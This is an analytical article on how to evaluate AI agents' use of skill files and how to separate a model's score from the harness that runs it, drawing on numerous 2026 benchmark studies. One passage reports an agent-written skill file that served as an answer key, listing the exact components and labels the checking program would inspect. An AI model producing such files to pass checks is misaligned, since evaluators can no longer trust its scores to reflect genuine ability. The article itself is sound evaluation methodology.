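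With more runs per task, the losses look less serious. Agents did worse with skill files on 13 of the 87 tasks, but the largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four of 54 runs, and some drops amounted to a single run. Researchers who read the transcripts found that some files prescribed an unnecessarily heavy method, displaced a better approach the model would have used by default, or relied on software the agent couldn't debug. They recommend that every procedure state when it applies and include a simpler fallback. The advice is sensible, but differences this small are weak evidence that the files caused the failures.

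The evidence on how long a skill file should be is also weak. The longest files helped least in both versions, lowering scores by 2.9 points in the first and raising them by 0.7 in the second. But only five tasks in the revised version had files of that length, and the order of the shorter categories changed between versions. The files were also compared across different tasks, so the longest ones may have helped less because they came with tasks that are harder to write a procedure for. A proper test would give agents a long and a short version of the same procedure for the same task.

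The loss from self-written procedures grew in the revised version, which tested them differently. One session of the agent wrote skill files without solving the task, and a new session then attempted the task with those files. The table gives pass rates in per cent.

| Model and harness | No skill files | Self-written | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
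| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

These losses of 8.1 to 11.5 points are weak evidence that the procedures were bad. In most of the Codex and Gemini runs that the researchers examined, the agent never opened the files it had written, so their contents couldn't have lowered its score. If those runs were typical, most of the loss for these two agents has another cause. They may not be typical, because the researchers chose tasks with extreme differences. With Claude, the two sessions shared a workspace, and on one task writing the files took up the whole run.

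Some self-written files caused errors. One gave the unit of the coordinates in a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agent's answer for the object's mass was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The curated file for the same task included a warning against that assumption. But ten days after the runs, the maintainers changed the checking program to also accept answers that assumed millimetres, so at least some of these failures came from a disputed answer key.

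### Whether the procedure contains the solution

If a skill file contains the answer to a test task, the gain measures copying. SkillsBench therefore prohibits several kinds of content in its skill files:

- File names, paths or identifiers from the task.
- Constants or other values from the task's specification.
- The exact sequence of commands that solves the task.
- References to the checking program's test cases or to the expected output.

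The file must also apply to a whole class of tasks, and its author should write it independently of the test. An AI agent checks each submission for leaks, the maintainers reject any task that fails, and human reviewers then examine the rest.

A task on flood risk shows how much a permitted file can still contain. The agent has to use US Geological Survey streamflow records to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without skill files, agents usually tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and one of 54 runs passed (1.9%). With the files, 37 passed (68.5%). The files identify the standard data source and a quirk in its format. They also name the distribution the Survey uses for flood frequency, Log-Pearson Type III, and give the exact Python library calls that fit it, with an explanation of the parameters.

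The obvious objection is that these files give the agent most of the solution. Someone else has already chosen the data, the method and the code, so the agent needs to know very little hydrology.

The files may nevertheless comply with every leakage rule. They describe a standard method that a hydrologist would use on other rivers too, and they don't list the stations at risk. They also don't seem to be an answer key, since 17 of the 54 runs still failed. The rules keep out details of the individual task, but they allow a file to name the method, and choosing the method is the main decision this task tests. The gain of 66.7 points is therefore good evidence that agents can carry out a named method, but not that they could have chosen it.

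One self-written skill file was a real answer key. The agent wrote it in the same environment that the checking program would later inspect. The file named the exact faulty components of a web application and listed every label that the program would check. Claude passed every run of that task with this file and none with the curated files, which gave general guidance and measuring tools.

Some of the curated files are harder to classify because they contain details of how the answer will be checked. Among the ten tasks with the largest gains, researchers found files that gave the exact output format the checking program inspects, or a property of the answer that it tests for. The revised paper advises people writing these files to concentrate on "verifier-facing detail an agent cannot infer". This is good advice in a workplace, where staff need to know what format a client requires, but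 it is difficult to reconcile with the rule that the files should be written independently of the test. An evaluator can avoid the problem by putting the required format in the task instructions, so that the agent sees it with or without the file.

The choice of tasks and files also favours large gains. SkillsBench accepts a task only if skill files make it significantly easier, and it draws its files from the best-rated quarter of those available. Its files average 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skill files overall. The gain of about 16 points is therefore an estimate for good procedures on tasks that need them, and it may not hold for a typical file on a typical task. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) adds that nearly all the evidence comes from agents that received the right file, whereas in practice agents must choose from whatever files are installed.

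To test whether a procedure is reusable, an evaluator can write new tasks of the same kind after the file is finished. For the flood file, these might cover other rivers and years, and include a station below a dam, where the standard method may not apply because the dam controls the flow. If the gain is as large on the new rivers, the file contains a reusable method. If the agent applies the standard method at the dam without comment, it is following the file without checking whether the method fits. The evaluator can also remove the data source, the name of the distribution and the code from the file one at a time to see which produces the gain.

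### The missing control: irrelevant text of the same length

As with retrieved documents, extra text alone can affect an agent's performance, so a test of a skill file also needs runs with irrelevant text of the same length and format. Both versions of the SkillsBench paper acknowledge that they lack this control.

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) gave agents data-science procedures written by a model. As a control, it used similarly long guidance on office supplies. Agents passed 68.3% of runs with no file, 67.5% with the data-science files and 66.9% with the office-supply files. The difference between the two kinds of file was 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.2 to +3.4). Neither the content nor the length of the files had a measurable effect, so the study can't show which of them causes the gain when a file does help.

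*SkillCenter* (2026) included a similar placebo of three irrelevant files. When a keyword search chose three files for the agent, it never did better with them than with the placebo or with no files. The study then ran a separate set of tasks that depended on conventions documented only in the right file. Supplying that file made a decisive difference, but only for models that didn't already know the conventions. The design partly guarantees this result, since an agent can't follow a convention it has no way to learn, but the result does show that a file's content can matter even when the added length does not.

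*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) compared useful files with harmful ones, which GPT-5.5 wrote in pairs with the same intended scope. On 30 tasks that involve operating everyday apps, an agent using the model Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23.0% of the time with no files, 40.0% with the useful ones and 20.0% with the harmful ones. Only the useful files raised the success rate, which suggests that the gain did not come merely from adding text. The study reports only overall rates, so the uncertainty is unknown, and the 3-point loss with harmful files may be due to chance.

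None of these studies ran the control on SkillsBench's own curated files. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) came closer by comparing the original files with four rewrites that ranged from general principles to step-by-step checklists. But the rewrites could differ in length, and none of the versions used irrelevant text. The share of the average gain that comes from added text alone is therefore still unmeasured. Length can hardly explain the result on the flood task, where the number of passing runs rose from 1 to 37, but it might explain part of a gain of 4 or 5 points.

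### Why procedures help

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, studied how having a procedure changes an agent's work. They recorded agents' runs, some successful and some not. From these recordings, they made both a cleaned-up log of what the agents had done and a skill file that condensed it into instructions. They then compared runs with no help, with the log and with the skill file, in 528 matched sets.

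A model read the transcripts and classified the role the skill file played. By this classification, in 65.7% of cases the file gave the agent a usable order of work, such as which set-up steps to run and what to check along the way. Jiang and colleagues call this procedural anchoring. The file supplied a fact the agent lacked in only 4.5% of cases. In the rest, it warned of a pitfall, went unused or misled the agent.

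The pattern of failures supports this explanation. The table shows how often, in per cent, each outcome occurred.

| Outcome | No help | Skill file |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 59.1 | 61.9 |
| Failure to set up the software environment | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| Wrong output format | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Error in the algorithm | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| Checking the work without running it | 12.5 | 11.7 |
| Running out of time | 1.7 | 4.4 |
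| Guidance misapplied or ignored | 0.8 | 10.0 |

Skill files almost eliminated set-up failures and more than halved format errors, but they did little to stop agents from choosing the wrong algorithm. They also introduced a new kind of failure, in which an agent applies a good procedure to the wrong case. The judging model made some mistakes, reporting misapplied guidance in 0.8% of runs that had no guidance.

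The 65.7% does not measure how much of the gain comes from steadier work, because agents succeeded in 59.1% of runs with no help, so many of the runs in which a file provided an order of work would have succeeded anyway. The success rate with skill files was only 2.8 points higher than with no help, although it was 6 points higher than with the logs. The human checks that Jiang and colleagues report cover their categories of success and failure, but not the judgments about what role each file played.

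The 4.5% also depends on where the files came from. Files condensed from agents' own runs may contain little that agents couldn't discover themselves. An expert can add facts that agents seldom find, such as the standard distribution for flood frequency, and SkillsBench reports its largest gains on tasks that require such specialist knowledge. The two results are compatible if procedures made from an agent's own runs mainly make its work more consistent, while expert procedures also supply knowledge it lacks.

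The average gain is small, but results differ widely between good and bad source material. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex passed 50.8% of SkillsBench runs with no help, 72.5% with skill files made from five successful runs, and only 45.0% with files made from five failed runs. The files appear to come from runs on the same tasks used for testing, so a file made from successful runs may contain part of the solution, which SkillsBench's leakage rules are meant to prevent.

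Jiang and colleagues also tested whether any short plan would help Gemini as much. On 26 command-line tasks, the agent passed 50.0% of runs unaided, 47.7% with a brief plan drawn from the task instructions, 59.2% with a template for writing tests first, and 79.2% with skill files made from successful runs. The gain therefore depended on the plan's content, though again some of that content may have been specific to the task.

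An evaluator can also score how an agent works separately from the result. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) work for Tessl, a company that runs a registry of skill files. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, they have one model generate tasks from a skill file and a second model grade each run twice, once on whether the agent achieved the goal and once on whether it followed the file's conventions. In one task, the agent has to repair a script that uses an outdated command. The first grade covers, for example, whether the script downloads the right model, and the second covers whether it uses the exact new command that the file prescribes.

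This helps the author of a new file, who has no ready-made test for it. But a large gain on the second grade is almost guaranteed, because an agent without the file has no reason to follow conventions it has never seen. Only the first grade shows whether the file improved the results.

### When the tools already correct the agent

*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit in security exercises. In each of 15 exercises, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden string. It attempted each exercise three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 180 runs. Only the written guidance differed between conditions; the tools stayed the same and returned strictly structured results, such as a typed list of open network ports.

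| Guidance | Length in tokens | Runs passed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions only | 591 | 35 of 45 (77.8%) | 20.1 minutes |
| Lessons from earlier sessions | 12,865 | 37 of 45 (82.2%) | 19.1 minutes |
| Attack templates | 17,253 | 38 of 45 (84.4%) | 18.5 minutes |
| Everything combined | 36,001 | 39 of 45 (86.7%) | 17.1 minutes |

The full set of guidance was 61 times as long as the tool definitions and added 8.9 points, a difference of four runs that was not statistically significant. Chacko and colleagues suggest that the tools made the guidance largely redundant. When an agent tries something that doesn't work, a precise and immediate response from the tool shows what went wrong, which the agent would otherwise learn partly from a procedure.

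More guidance may have hurt the agent's performance in one exercise, which required it to infer a secret from how long a program took to respond. The agent succeeded in two of three attempts with the templates but in only one of three with all the guidance combined, apparently because the lessons from earlier sessions led it towards an unsuitable technique. Three attempts per condition are too few to tell whether the extra guidance caused the difference.

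The study is weak evidence that the guidance has no effect, because its estimate is so uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −6.8 to +24.6 points, which includes the SkillsBench average. With 45 runs per condition, a true gain of 16 points would have reached significance only a little more than half the time. Chacko and colleagues concede that an agent that already passes 77.8% of runs has little room to improve. The full guidance cut the agent's failures from ten to six, a normalised gain of 40%, which is higher than any model's in the first version of SkillsBench. The same four-run difference can therefore look negligible or large, depending on the measure.

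The agent also received all the guidance at the start, instead of opening parts of it when needed as it could with real skill files, so it had more text to handle.

The experiment did not test the explanation about tools, because the quality of the tools' feedback never varied. An evaluator could test it by running each exercise with structured tool results and with raw text output, each with and without the guidance. If Chacko and colleagues are right, the guidance should help more when the output is raw. The exercises would have to be hard enough that the agent fails about half of them without the guidance, so that there are failures for the guidance to prevent.

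## Testing whether an agent can find, adapt and write procedures

SkillsBench supplies each task with suitable skill files. In practice, an agent may have dozens of files installed and thousands more to search, and often nobody has written one for the task. The agent then has to choose which files to open, search for others, or adapt one meant for a different task. It may also write its own. An agent can be good at one of these and poor at another, so an evaluator should test them separately.

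### How much of the benefit survives

In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) started from ideal conditions and removed one kind of help at a time. They collected 34,198 public skill files and ran 84 SkillsBench tasks three times each under six conditions. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Files available | Pass rate (%) | Change in points | Ability the step tests |
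|---|---|---|---|
| Curated files, with an order to load them all | 55.4 | – | – |
| Curated files, loading left to the agent | 51.2 | −4.2 | Choosing |
| Curated files mixed with similar ones | 43.5 | −7.7 | Choosing |
| Five files the agent finds in the whole collection | 40.1 | −3.4 | Searching |
| The same search, with the curated files removed | 38.4 | −1.7 | Adapting |
| No files | 35.4 | −3.0 | – |

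Claude scored 20.0 points higher when told to load the curated files than when it had no files. This gain fell by 11.9 points when the choice was left to Claude, by another 3.4 when it also had to search, and by another 1.7 when the curated files were removed and it had to adapt others. The remaining 3.0 points amount to about eight of 252 runs, which could be due to chance.

Performance fell most when Claude had to choose which files to use, because it often left good ones unopened. It opened every curated file in 49% of runs when only those files were available, and in 31% when the researchers mixed in similar ones.

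The search worked fairly well. When Claude wrote its own queries and could search by both keyword and meaning, its top five results contained on average 65.5% of a task's curated files. That share was 47.0% when the task description was the only query, and 26.6% when Claude could search only by keyword. Missing a third of the curated files lowered the score by only 3.4 points, probably because Claude would have left many of them unopened anyway.

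The 1.7 points for adapting are probably too low for a similar reason. Once the curated files were removed, Claude opened a file in only 16.3% of runs, so its score mostly reflects work done without files. To measure adapting by itself, an evaluator can instruct the agent to load whatever it has found.

The starting gain of 20 points may also be inflated, because some curated files nearly give the solution, as Liu and colleagues note about the flood task.

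The same calculation gives a different picture for two other models.

| Points | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with an order to load | 20.0 | 16.7 | 20.7 |
| Lost through choosing and searching | 15.3 | 5.0 | 14.5 |
| Lost when the curated files were gone | 1.7 | 13.7 | 7.0 |
| Left over | 3.0 | −2.0 | −0.8 |

Kimi opened files readily, and instructing it to load them did not change its score. It lost most of its gain only when the curated files were removed. Both Kimi and Qwen then scored below their own results without files, but only by about five and two runs out of 252. This is good evidence that the files had stopped helping, but weak evidence that they did harm. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant files mislead weaker models more easily. Kimi and Qwen did open files more often than Claude at this stage (37.7% and 54.8% of runs), but each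 model ran in a different harness, which may explain part of the difference.

### Choosing among files

Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports that an agent in a programming test showed the same tendency not to open files. Vercel, which develops the web framework Next.js, gave the agent a skill file with documentation for functions too new to be in the model's training data.

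| Documentation | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Skill file | 53% |
| Skill file, with an instruction to use it | 79% |
| Index of the documentation in every context | 100% |

In 56% of cases, the agent never opened the skill file. With the instruction, it opened the file in over 95% of cases, but the wording mattered. When the instruction told the agent to open the file before anything else, it wrote one web page correctly but missed a necessary change to the project's settings. When the instruction told it to look through the project first, it got both right.

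Vercel names neither the model nor the number of tasks. The smallest number that fits all its published pass rates is 19, which would make the rise from 53% to 79% a difference of five tasks. The skill file alone had no effect, and the agent's failure to open it in some cases doesn't fully explain this. The agent opened the file in 44% of cases, and if each opening had helped as much as it did under the instruction, the pass rate should have risen by about 12 points. With 19 tasks, that is only about two tasks, so the lack of improvement may be due to chance.

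The index listed where to find each document, so the agent that got the perfect score still had to choose the right one to open. The index also came with an instruction to prefer the documentation to the model's own knowledge, which may have produced some of the gain. Vercel still recommends skill files for specific jobs that a user starts, such as upgrading a project to a new version.

An agent may open a file without following it. *Skill-Use* (2026) separately scores whether an agent opens the relevant file, follows its steps and avoids the operations it forbids, using 177 tasks built around 79 real skill files. The best combination of model and harness scored 0.613 out of 1 overall. Failures to open a file occurred independently of failures to follow it.

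Choosing a procedure also includes rejecting all of them when none fits. *EconSkills* (Quan and Liu, 2026) tested this on live economic websites. GPT-5 wrote 50 procedures, each from a solved task, such as finding the European Central Bank's exchange rate for a given date. An agent using GPT-5-mini then attempted 360 tasks once under each condition, with the chosen procedures already in its context. For 150 of these tasks, the collection included a procedure for the same kind of lookup. The table gives success rates in per cent.

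| Procedures in the context | 150 tasks with a match | 210 tasks without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 16.7 |
| All 50 | 18.0 | 6.7 |
| Five most relevant by search | 48.0 | 14.3 |
| Five at random | 41.3 | 12.4 |
| One, marked as optional | 46.0 | 11.4 |

The agent did much worse when given all the procedures than when given none, even when the matching procedure was among them. Its best result with a matching procedure, 48.0%, is only six tasks above the baseline. GPT-5 also wrote the procedures from 50 of the 150 tasks. On the 100 new tasks, the agent solved 45 both with the matching procedure marked as optional and with no procedure.

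When no procedure matched the task, every set of procedures lowered the success rate. Quan and Liu saw runs in which a nearly relevant procedure kept the agent on the wrong page, and they recommend supplying a procedure only when its stated conditions fit the task. However, five random procedures did slightly more harm than the five nearest ones, so the extra text may have contributed as much to the drop as the misleading advice.

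A file can also be on the right topic and still lack what the task requires. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* describes a task that involves converting laboratory results to common units. The most relevant public file was a medical unit converter, but it needed the original unit as input, and working that out was part of the task. Another file included reference ranges that help to identify the unit. The researchers reordered the candidates by how many of the task's required operations each one supported. The new first choice raised pass rates by 4.35 to 5.80 points across three configurations. That is only three or four of 69 runs, and the researchers devised the method after studying the same tasks.

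When a task needs several files, the agent also has to combine them. The same study took 41 tasks with at least three files each and changed only the instructions for using them. The plain instructions were to use the files. Each other version added an order of use, a series of stages with a goal for each, or a map of which step needs which earlier output. The table gives pass rates in per cent.

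| Model | No files | Plain | Order | Stages | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7 | 52.0 | 52.9 | 55.3 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.0 | 39.8 | 48.0 | 51.2 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 11.4 | 21.1 | 22.0 | 25.2 | 27.6 |

In one task, the agent had to read dates and totals from photographed receipts and enter them in a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the map, which told it to save the text it had read before extracting the figures. It failed all nine runs with the other three sets of instructions. In one of the successful runs, it went back to the saved text, corrected the figures and rebuilt the spreadsheet.

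The researchers wrote these plans themselves, so the gains show how much a good plan helps. An evaluator who supplies a plan is no longer testing whether the agent can make one.

### Adapting a file to the task

Liu and colleagues recovered much of the lost benefit by having the agent rewrite the files before the scored attempt. The agent read the files it had found, tried the task without access to the checking program, noted which advice had worked and wrote a new set of files. In one task, which involved splitting a neural network across several processors, the agent at first opened only one of two partly relevant files and failed. The rewritten file combined the useful parts of both, and the agent passed.

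They tried this on SkillsBench and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that has no curated files. The table gives pass rates (%) with the files as found and after rewriting.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, curated files in the collection | 40.1 → 48.2 | 33.5 → 26.7 | 26.7 → 30.8 |
| SkillsBench, curated files removed | 38.4 → 37.9 | 19.8 → 23.1 | 19.7 → 21.5 |
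| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.4 → 65.5 | 50.6 → 56.2 | 44.2 → 49.1 |

Improving each file without seeing the task used fewer resources but was less effective. It changed Claude's scores by no more than 2 points in any row.

Rewriting helped Claude only when the collection contained relevant files. A model rated how well Claude's files covered each task on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was about 4.0 in the first and last rows and 3.5 in the middle one. Liu and colleagues conclude that rewriting multiplies the value of existing files but doesn't generate new knowledge. Kimi lost 6.8 points where coverage was good and gained 3.3 where it was poor, which doesn't fit this conclusion well. The researchers suggest that Kimi may have misjudged which files were useful.

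The agent also gets an extra attempt at the task, and its notes from that attempt could help regardless of which files it started with. Claude's middle row is a partial check on this, because Claude had an extra attempt there too. It opened files far more often than before (61.1% of runs, up from 16.3%), but its score didn't rise. On Terminal-Bench there is no such check, but an evaluator can add one by letting the agent try the task with no files, write notes and start again.

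Sometimes adapting means dropping the recommended method. In an exam-scheduling task from *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, the instructions allowed any method, but the skill files favoured integer programming, which is exact but often slow. DeepSeek passed all three runs without the files and ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 passed all three with the same files. In one of those runs, the system stopped GPT-5.5's exact solver, so the model switched to an approximate method and produced a valid timetable. A test of adapting should therefore include tasks where the file's method is allowed but impractical, and should not penalise an agent for finding a better one.

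### Writing procedures from memory

In SkillsBench, agents did slightly worse with procedures they had written for themselves before starting. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result on 382 workplace tasks. The study used 22 handcrafted skill files and a model-written version of each. Thirteen models answered every task in a single call, without tools, and the prompt included a handcrafted file, a model-written file or neither.

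The researchers give detailed results for the four job roles in which files made the most difference. In 37 of the 52 combinations of model and role, agents fully solved more tasks with the model-written files than with the handcrafted ones, and in 13 they fully solved fewer.

This is an easier test than it sounds, because the researchers adapted the handcrafted files from public sources, whose quality is often mediocre, and made the model-written versions broader in scope. All 13 models also received the same files, so the result doesn't show that each model could have written its own. Even counting whichever version did better, the files added only 2.8 points on average. GPT-5.4 solved 38.5% of project management tasks with no file, 44.6% with the handcrafted files and 33.8% with the model-written ones.

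The two studies also gave agents the files in different ways. In the revised SkillsBench experiment, agents had to open the files they had written, and many never did, while Belikova and colleagues put the text in the prompt. Some of the disagreement between the studies therefore comes from whether agents chose to use the files rather than how well the files were written.

### Writing procedures from experience

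An agent that has already attempted similar tasks has more material for writing a procedure. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), six models attempted half of the tasks in each of five fields. Five models then turned the records of those attempts into skill files, and the original six attempted the other half with a skill file in the prompt. Because the second half was kept separate, the files could not contain the answers to it.

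The files raised scores in 75% of the 150 combinations of writer, user and field, and lowered them in 25%. They lowered scores in 13% of combinations for spreadsheets and for software repair, but in 47% for simulated household chores. Chance alone would lower scores in about half of the combinations, which is close to the household result.

A model that was good at a task was not necessarily good at writing files for it. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 scored highest without files (37.2%), but the files it wrote helped the six models least, raising their scores by 1.7 points on average. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored only 25.0% without files, but its files helped most, by 5.9 points. GPT-5.4 gained 4.3 points from its own file and 14.7 from Flash-Lite's. Evaluators should therefore test how well a model writes files separately from how well it uses them, by having several models use each file.

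The economic procedures that GPT-5 wrote also helped when the agent received the right one. On 100 new tasks of the same kinds, with changes such as a different date or country, GPT-5-mini succeeded in 41.0% of runs with no procedure and 49.3% with the matching one. Success rose on 27 tasks and fell on 12, and a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Quan and Liu found that giving the agent the raw record of the solved task, with only its answer removed, lowered success to 7.0%. The record was full of details from the old task, and agents given it usually stopped early.

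Revising a skill file from records of past runs can also make it too narrow. Belikova and colleagues tested five systems that do this. One of them, EvoSkill, raised the share of checks passed by 14.9 points on the tasks it had learned from but lowered it by 2.7 points on new ones. Revising a file on handling PDFs improved results by 11.7 points for project managers when the system used their tasks, and by 6.2 points for data scientists when it used theirs. When the two groups swapped files, scores fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

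More varied source material often helped. With broad material, the five systems' results on new tasks changed by between −3.9 and +18.0 points, compared with −2.7 to +2.5 points with narrow material. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 73.1% with files drawn from several models' runs and between 36.0% and 59.4% with files drawn from a single model's runs.

### Whether the agent needs the file at all

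An agent that improves over a series of tasks may be learning only from its history, not from the files it writes. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by comparing three versions of an agent on 100 tasks in a field, ordered from easy to hard, with feedback after each task. One version could write and revise skill files. Another kept the same history and feedback but could not write files, and a third started every task afresh.

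Across two models and three fields, the average score was 0.469 for agents that started afresh, 0.585 for those with history alone and 0.582 for those with history and files. Without the history-only condition, the files would have seemed to add 0.113. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on questions with one exact answer rose from 0.321 to 0.857 with history, whether or not it also had the files.

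The average combines results that differed by kind of task. Agents with files did better than agents with history alone on exact-answer questions in five of six comparisons and tied in the other, but did worse on open-ended answers in five of six. Guan and colleagues suggest that files help an agent follow fixed procedures consistently but keep it using old solutions when a task needs a new one. *SkillLearnBench* (2026), which compares four ways of generating files, reports a similar pattern, with benefits on clear, repeatable workflows and some losses on open-ended tasks.

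History was useful here, which is consistent with GPT-5-mini's score of 7.0% with a raw record. The agents in *ContinualSkillBench* had their own work on many tasks and feedback on each, while GPT-5-mini had one long record of someone else's browsing.

Model strength explains part of the disagreement over whether agents can write procedures. GPT-4o, the weakest model that Guan and colleagues tested, accumulated more files than GPT-5.3-Codex but reused them less, which suggests that its files described single tasks rather than general methods. But GPT-5.4's poor spreadsheet files show that strength isn't enough. The source material matters at least as much. A model writing procedures from memory can add little that it wouldn't recall during the task, whereas a record of past runs contains facts about the tools and sites that the model had to discover. The benefit of using such records still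 depends on new tasks resembling the old ones.

### Matching the test to the claim

Few agents need all of these abilities. The table lists what an evaluator should require before accepting each claim.

| Claim about the agent | What to test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| It can carry out this procedure | Using a file already in the context | The same tasks with no file |
| It works with our installed files | Choosing among all of them, with some tasks that none fits | An order to load the right files |
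| It can find procedures for itself | Searching the full collection | The right files supplied |
| It can handle jobs nobody has written up | Adapting the nearest files, with an order to load them | No files, and an extra attempt with no files |
| It can write procedures for other agents | New tasks, with several models using each file | No file, and a handcrafted file |
| It improves with experience by writing files | New tasks after a series of earlier ones | The same history and feedback without files |

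Suppose the electronics shop has 60 procedures. Its agent handles 85% of requests correctly when told which procedure to load and 83% when it chooses for itself. On requests that no procedure covers, it handles 55% correctly with the nearest one loaded and 56% with none. The shop can rely on the agent to choose and follow its procedures, but has no evidence that the agent can adapt them. Someone should therefore write a procedure for the shop's planned trade-in scheme before it launches.

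## Separating the model from the software that runs it

An agent's score can change greatly even when the model, the tasks and the documents stay the same. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an extreme case from September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well agents learn unfamiliar games, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness (the software that runs the model) and 99.9% in another.

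### One model, two harnesses

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are turn-based and come without instructions. The agent has to discover what its actions do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score compares the agent's performance on each level with a human baseline, the median number of actions taken by people who completed that level. Astra's 99.9% therefore reflects efficiency as well as success and is not the share of games it solved.

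Because a game takes many actions, the result depends on what information the model retains from one action to the next. The Standard harness carries forward only the visible notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and it shortens long histories by compaction, as OpenAI's Codex does. For each level of reasoning effort, the table gives Astra's two scores in per cent, the gap between them in points, and the cost of each test to the nearest thousand dollars.

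| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Gap | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

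The two headline scores come from different effort levels. When both harnesses use the same level, the gap between them ranges from 35.9 points at maximum effort to 80.5 at low effort. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, which is too close to 100% to measure how much reasoning adds.

ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the like-for-like figure because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news stories, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's Standard score of 62.7%.

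On its launch page, OpenAI cites the 99.9% and claims that Astra has reached the test's ceiling. It had already argued for such settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company argues that evaluators should use these settings because it trains its models with them and uses them in its products.

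The adapter result is the relevant one for someone who will use Astra with OpenAI's own context management. The Standard result is better for comparing models, but an identical interface can still suit some models more than others. A model that learned in training to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more performance when the harness discards that reasoning. To find out how much this affects the ranking, an evaluator would have to give the other models equivalent memory too.

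ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence), because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed goals. It has promised to publish both kinds of result and now distinguishes them on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Other harnesses add more than memory. In one called PRO-LONG, Astra could run code and wrote its own maze solver, so ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together. Strands Agents, an open-source harness project, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. The developer is reporting on its own product, so the claim needs an independent run on games the developer has not seen.

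### Running every model in every harness

To separate the effect of the model, m, from that of the harness, h, an evaluator runs every model in every harness on the same tasks, several times each. The score in each run is then

Y = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h) + ε.

Here μ is the overall average, α is how far a model's average across the harnesses is above or below μ, and β is the same measure for a harness's average across the models. The interaction, γ, is the part of a model-harness pair's score that these averages don't predict, and ε is the variation between repeated runs. With only one run of each pair, the evaluator can't tell γ from ε.

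For two models, A and B, and two harnesses, 1 and 2, the interaction is easiest to calculate as a difference between differences:

I = (A₁ − A₂) − (B₁ − B₂).

If I is zero, changing the harness raises or lowers both models' scores equally, so the gap between them stays the same. An interaction can change the gap without reversing the ranking. If A scores 80% and 70% in the two harnesses and B scores 60% and 58%, the interaction is 8 percentage points, but A leads in both.

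*MedicalHarness* (2026) compares harnesses on medical tasks, keeping the tasks, model version, context window, time limit and random seeds the same. It runs each harness as released, with its own prompts, tool formats, retries and stopping rules. This measures the product people would use, but it can't show which feature caused a difference. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) also runs each harness with its own prompts, but it fixes the sampling settings, which control how random the model's output is. *MedicalHarness* counts those settings as part of the harness, so two studies can compare the same products and still measure different things.

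Testing every model with every harness is expensive. *When Agents Fail* (2026) pairs up to four models with four harnesses on six tests. Its summary alone, which uses the three models that could be run on every test, covers 72 configurations and 35,472 scheduled attempts. An evaluator with a smaller budget can pair two models with two harnesses and spend the rest of it on repeated runs.

### A ranking that reverses

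Ramp, a business software company, ran models on a coding test in each model's own harness and in a generic one that offers only a command line. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) relays the results. The table gives the percentage of tasks that two of the models solved.

| | Own harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70.4 | 60.6 | −9.8 |
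| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.8 | 71.2 | +3.4 |
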